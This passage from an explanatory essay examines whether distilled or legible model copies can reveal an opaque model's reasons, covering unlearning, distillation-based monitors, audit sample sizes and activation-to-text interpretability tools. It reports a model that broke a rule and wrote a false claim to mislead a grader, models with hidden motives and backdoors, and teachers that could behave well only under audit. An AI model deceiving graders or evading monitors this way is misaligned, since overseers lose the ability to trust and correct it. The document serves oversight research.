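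All three models gave nearly the same outputs before the test, so comparing those outputs could not have revealed which one still had the ability. As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose a model's score on Korean is $a \times s$, where $a$ is its ability and $s$ is a switch. Unlearning sets $s$ to 0 but leaves $a$ at 1, so the score is 0. A fresh student starts with both at 0.1, so its score is already only 0.01 and distillation has almost nothing to correct.

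Fine-tuning both towards a score of 1, by minimising $\tfrac12(as-1)^2$ with a learning rate of 0.1, brings the unlearned model to 0.76 after ten steps and the student to 0.06. Training only has to turn the unlearned model's switch back on, while in the student it also has to build the ability.

In practice, developers have no ideal model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore applied one of three existing unlearning methods to a model and distilled the result into a student with the same architecture but random weights. The students relearned the suppressed abilities much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data.

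A poor teacher weakened the effect, and the student can copy whatever the teacher still shows of the suppressed ability. The best arithmetic teacher got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. Another teacher got 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

### The cost of starting again

Training a student from random weights is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damage a copy of the unlearned model and repair it by distillation:

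$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise at the scale normally used to start training. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a fresh network. One comparison used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which shrinks every weight to 40% of its value and adds a little noise.

More damage made the student more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. In the language setting, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which may matter more, since labelling all of it is often impractical.

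The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, an existing 2-billion-parameter model, when the aim was to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The method again slowed relearning, but the student scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general performance. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

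### What reaches the student

These results suggest that a student with fresh or unrelated weights usually doesn't learn whatever has no effect on its teacher's outputs on the distillation inputs. This applies to both the £13,337 loan request, which never appeared in those inputs, and the teacher's suppressed Korean, which no longer appears in its outputs.

Shared starting weights are an exception because they allow subliminal learning, and a student that starts as a lightly damaged copy of the teacher may keep part of a suppressed ability. In the other exceptions, the information does reach the student, but people may not notice it. It can be in small changes to the teacher's probabilities, in phrasing spread across thousands of answers, or in training images that contain the trigger. Reading the teacher's answers and finding nothing wrong is therefore not enough to assume that the rule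 protects the student.

CTGT's finance models did not pick up censorship from DeepSeek, their teacher. This looks like an everyday example of loss, though the students may have learned little of any kind from DeepSeek, which would make the missing censorship less surprising. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports that a model trained on its own answers reached the same finance score.

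The students in these experiments were ordinary language models and image classifiers, none of them legible. The backdoored prototype networks described earlier got their backdoors from direct training, not from a teacher. A decision tree should follow the rule more strictly than a neural network, because it cannot contain an ability that none of its branches uses. A sparse transformer or a prover could still contain an unused ability, particularly if it began as a copy of its teacher.

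## Using a legible copy to oversee an opaque model

Whether it matters that a student holds an unused ability, or has lost its teacher's postcode rule, depends on what people want the student for. They can deploy it in place of the teacher. They can inspect it to learn about the teacher, which stays in service. Or they can run it beside the teacher as a monitor that raises an alarm when the two disagree, or when the student's own reasons look wrong. These uses need different things to be true:

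| Use | Premise | Outcomes that break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy the student | People can see every reason the student acts on | Carried over out of sight |
| Inspect the student to learn about the teacher | The student has the teacher's reasons, in plain view | Carried over out of sight, replaced or lost |
| Run the student as a monitor | Where the teacher misbehaves, the student disagrees or shows a bad reason | Carried over out of sight and, in part, replaced |

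Inspecting a student that has lost the postcode rule won't reveal the rule, but the student is excellent for monitoring the network. In the bank's example with 10,000 applicants, it disagrees with the network about exactly the 200 people whom the rule rejected. The student that kept the rule disagrees about 300 unrelated applicants, so its disagreements don't help identify the people the rule rejected. At the city lender, the tree that replaced postcode with college disagrees with the network about only 50 of the 500 people whom the network rejects for their postcode.

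A bank that trains its monitor for the highest possible fidelity is therefore training it to share the network's faults.

### Doing without the teacher

If the bank only wants a model to deploy, it may not need a teacher. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advises training a legible model directly on the data. She argues that a copy misdescribes the original wherever the two disagree, and that if they never disagreed, the original would be unnecessary.

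She also disputes that legible models are much less accurate than opaque ones. She reports that for tabular data with meaningful columns, simple models often do about as well as complex ones once the data has been properly prepared. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. More generally, she argues that many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, so there is a fair chance that one of them is simple.

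I find this convincing for the bank, whose data are in a table. Training on repayment records also removes one source of hidden reasons, although the records may contain unfair patterns of their own.

This argument is much less convincing for language models. Gao and colleagues think their sparse transformers are unlikely ever to match the abilities of leading models, because they need much more computation. Even if they needed less, the circuits behind complex behaviour would be extremely large, and some of what capable models do may have no simple description. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a safe system has to be roughly as capable and efficient as the unsafe alternatives, because competition will otherwise push developers towards those.

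### Distilling a trusted team

Christiano's own proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, runs in the opposite direction from the bank's. The teacher is a person working with AI assistants, and the student is an ordinary opaque network. Suppose the task is to be a good personal assistant:

1. Train a model to imitate a human assistant.
2. Give the human many copies of it. One schedules meetings, another orders lunch, another balances the client's budget, and the human combines their work. This is amplification, because the team can do more than the human alone.
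3. Train a new model to reproduce the team's decisions quickly. This is distillation.
4. Give the human copies of the new model and repeat.

The purpose is to train models on tasks that nobody can grade directly. As OpenAI describes it, people break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the previous round's models can solve, and the combined solutions become training data for the next round.

Distillation is meant to preserve good behaviour by training the new model narrowly. The model learns to imitate the team, or gets frequent feedback on single actions, rather than learning to pursue a distant result by whatever means work. If the team behaves well and the new model only does what the team would have done, the new model should behave well too. The proposal explicitly depends on distillation not introducing misaligned goals or losing important parts of what the overseer values.

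One critic accepted this for imitation but thought it unsafe to have the student maximise a reward from the team. Another worried that a student rewarded for reasonable-looking actions would create situations that made some action look especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a threat so that people can watch him defeat it. One reply was to reward each action by the change in how good the situation looks to a person, $V(s_1) - V(s_0)$, so that the villain loses as much by creating the threat as he gains by ending it. But these changes add up to the final value minus the initial one, so over a long period the student is again pursuing a distant result. The defence was to keep the periods short.

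Christiano has also warned that good average performance is not enough, because a powerful system that fails rarely can still do irreversible damage.

The experiments in earlier sections give reasons to doubt even pure imitation. Tang and Yen's student models became readier to accept harm to people after training only on correct science answers. Imitation can also lose good dispositions. Suppose the human assistant would refuse to forge a signature, but no client in the training data ever asks for a forgery. The team's decisions then never show this refusal, so the student can't learn it, as with the £13,337 backdoor. If each round has an independent 1% chance of losing the disposition, the chance that it lasts 50 rounds is only about 60% ($0.99^{50}$).

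If the legible copy lost one of the opaque model's reasons, the whole oversight scheme would fail, whereas in the loan example such a loss was at worst a nuisance for the analyst.

### No deception circuit in the copy

Evan Hubinger has written about microscope AI, a way of using an opaque model without deploying it, and credits the idea to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. People train a model to predict some part of the world, study its internals to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The model has fewer ways to do harm because it never acts.

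A legible copy might serve as a microscope, a model that people study to learn about the world. If the copy replaces the network's reasons with different ones, that does less damage here than in an audit. Someone who wants to know which applicants repay their loans can use a rule from the copy as long as it is true of applicants, even if the network doesn't use that rule. But an auditor who wants to know whether the network is safe needs to know whether the network uses it.

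Gao and colleagues proposed bridged sparse models for narrow subjects such as deception, with safety in mind. Choosing the training text is difficult because a bridged copy learns what the dense model does on that text. If the dense model deceives people only in situations nobody has thought of, nothing in its training would push the copy to learn the mechanism behind the deception.

They also propose building larger legible models, up to about GPT-3's ability, and looking for patterns in their circuits that recur in dense models. This is a more modest and safer use of a legible model, since the patterns would only be hints about what to look for in the original.

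Suppose researchers build the deception copy and find no deception circuit in it. The original could still have one, because a copy with the same outputs may lack a mechanism that the original has. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of interpretability.

How much such a result is worth depends on how often the copy would have revealed a mechanism that was really there. Let $p$ be the overseer's initial probability that the teacher has the mechanism, and $s$ the chance that inspecting the copy reveals it if so. If the inspection never raises a false alarm, finding nothing changes the probability to

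$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 10%, the results are:

| Chance that the copy would reveal the mechanism | Probability that the teacher has it, after finding nothing |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

So a clean copy is good evidence about the opaque model in the first row and almost no evidence in the last. Nobody has measured which row a bridged sparse model belongs in.

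Barez and colleagues suggest finding a mathematical bound on how far the computations of two models can differ when the copy reconstructs the original to a given accuracy. They also suggest interchange intervention, in which a researcher runs the original on two inputs, moves one activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes as the copy predicts. Researchers can also use this comparison as a training objective for the copy.

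Suppose the bank's student has a channel for local colleges, which someone has matched to an activation in the network that actually records the postcode. Two applicants both live in a penalised postcode, but only the first went to a local college. Moving the second applicant's college value into the first one's run changes the student's decision from rejection to approval. Making the same swap in the network doesn't change its decision, because both applicants live in a penalised postcode. This mismatch shows that the student uses college in place of postcode. If the analyst had only used pairs who differed in both college and postcode, both models' decisions would have changed together and she would have missed the replacement.

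### One bad answer in 1,000

Suppose a teacher model misbehaves on 1 input in 1,000, and its student behaves well on those inputs and matches the teacher on all the others. The student's fidelity is 99.9%, which most people would consider excellent. But auditing the student won't reveal the teacher's misbehavior, however many inputs the auditor tries, because the student didn't copy it.

She has to audit the teacher. If she draws $n$ inputs at random, the chance that all of them miss the misbehaviour is $0.999^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one case, she needs

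$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

so 2,995 inputs. The number grows in proportion as the fault gets rarer:

| Rate of misbehaviour | Fidelity of a student that never misbehaves | Random inputs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 2,995,731 |

An auditor may see a bad answer without recognising it. If she recognises only one in five, as might happen with loan letters that all cite a plausible debt ratio, she needs nearly 15,000 inputs instead of 2,995.

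She can use the student as a monitor by running both models on the 2,995 inputs and reading only the three or so where their answers differ. A real student also makes ordinary copying errors. If those errors make it differ from the teacher on another 2% of inputs, she has about 60 harmless disagreements to read alongside the three that matter, which is still far less work than reading all 2,995.

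All of this assumes that her random inputs resemble the ones the teacher receives in use. The phrase that triggers a backdoor may never appear in a random sample, and a teacher that can distinguish an audit from real use might misbehave only during real use.

### Tests an overseer could run

Before relying on a legible copy, an overseer could train a control student with the same design and inputs, but with real outcomes in place of the teacher's answers. A postcode branch that appears in both students may come from the lending data, while one that appears only in the distilled student more likely comes from the teacher. *Distill-and-Compare* uses a similar pair of models. The overseer could also check the result by swapping teachers, as Google DeepMind did.

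She should train several distilled trees and several controls, because a tree can change from one random draw to the next. A branch that appears in 18 of 20 distilled trees and 3 of 20 controls is good evidence, while comparing one tree of each kind proves little. The bank would also have to train both kinds on approved applicants only, because the others have no repayment records.

She could also plant known reasons in copies of the teacher, distil each copy, and ask inspectors to look for the reasons in the students without telling them what she planted. This would measure $s$, which determines how much evidence a clean copy provides. If the inspectors found all 20 of 20 planted reasons, she could be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 86%, because a lower rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). The figure would apply only to reasons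 like the planted ones. A reason that arose on its own during a teacher's long training could be more diffuse and harder to see.

Finally, she could compare teacher and student on inputs unlike those used for distillation, such as applicants whose postcode and college rarely occur together. For a language model, useful inputs would include situations where a bad disposition would have consequences, such as Tang and Yen's workplace scenarios.

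The planting test is the most informative of these tests, but it also takes the most work, because each planted reason requires training a new teacher and a new student.

### Turning activations into text

An overseer can avoid replacement and loss in a distilled student by reading the original model's activations instead. These are long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret directly, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that translates them into ordinary language.

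To build it, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two further copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ takes an activation $h$ and writes a short explanation. The reconstructor $R$ takes only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Both first learn from summaries of text that Claude wrote, and then train together to minimise

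$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

The idea is that if $R$ can rebuild the activation from an explanation, the explanation must contain much of the activation's information. The finished tools account for 60 to 80% of the variation in activations, so the explanations could easily omit a rare reason.

In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it had not. The explanations of its activations described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned one. In another experiment, researchers edited explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, changing a "reward" for even numbers to a "penalty". They turned the edited text back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so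 the explanations had captured something that affected its behaviour.

Anthropic also tested the translation tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor using the tool identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

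This is real progress, but the rate is still low. If the rate in this test is a fair guide to $s$, an overseer who starts with a 10% probability of a hidden motive and finds nothing should still put it at almost 9%.

The explanations can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tool for Opus 4.6 on claims about the text the model was reading, which can be checked against that text. About 64% of claims about the general theme were right, but only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details. Claims about the model's own reasoning are much harder to check, so the researchers look for themes that recur over many words, and Anthropic tries to confirm findings by other methods before trusting them fully.

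Other researchers found a deeper problem in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They deliberately started the tool's training on false summaries. After training, the tool accounted for 68% of the variation in activations, against 70% for one started on honest summaries, yet 99.3% of what it wrote about the text was false. Even the tool started on honest summaries was right only 7.6% of the time, so neither was close to Anthropic's in quality. The false explanations usually quoted the last word correctly, which may have been enough for a good reconstruction. They may also have been wrong in regular ways that the reconstructor learned to decode, much as a concept score can carry information that its name doesn't cover. A good reconstruction score, like a good fidelity score, therefore doesn't establish that a person reading the text will learn the truth.

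Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code in their own tools. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

Reading individual neurons doesn't require training a translator. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. This comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The test models included some with backdoors and some with traits from subliminal learning. The method requires the base model, which the developer of a language model usually has but an outside auditor may not.

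In May 2026, Anthropic thought its tool for translating activations into text needed too much compute for large-scale monitoring, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. By December, tools of this kind formed the basis of monitors the company runs in production, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The need for them has grown, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
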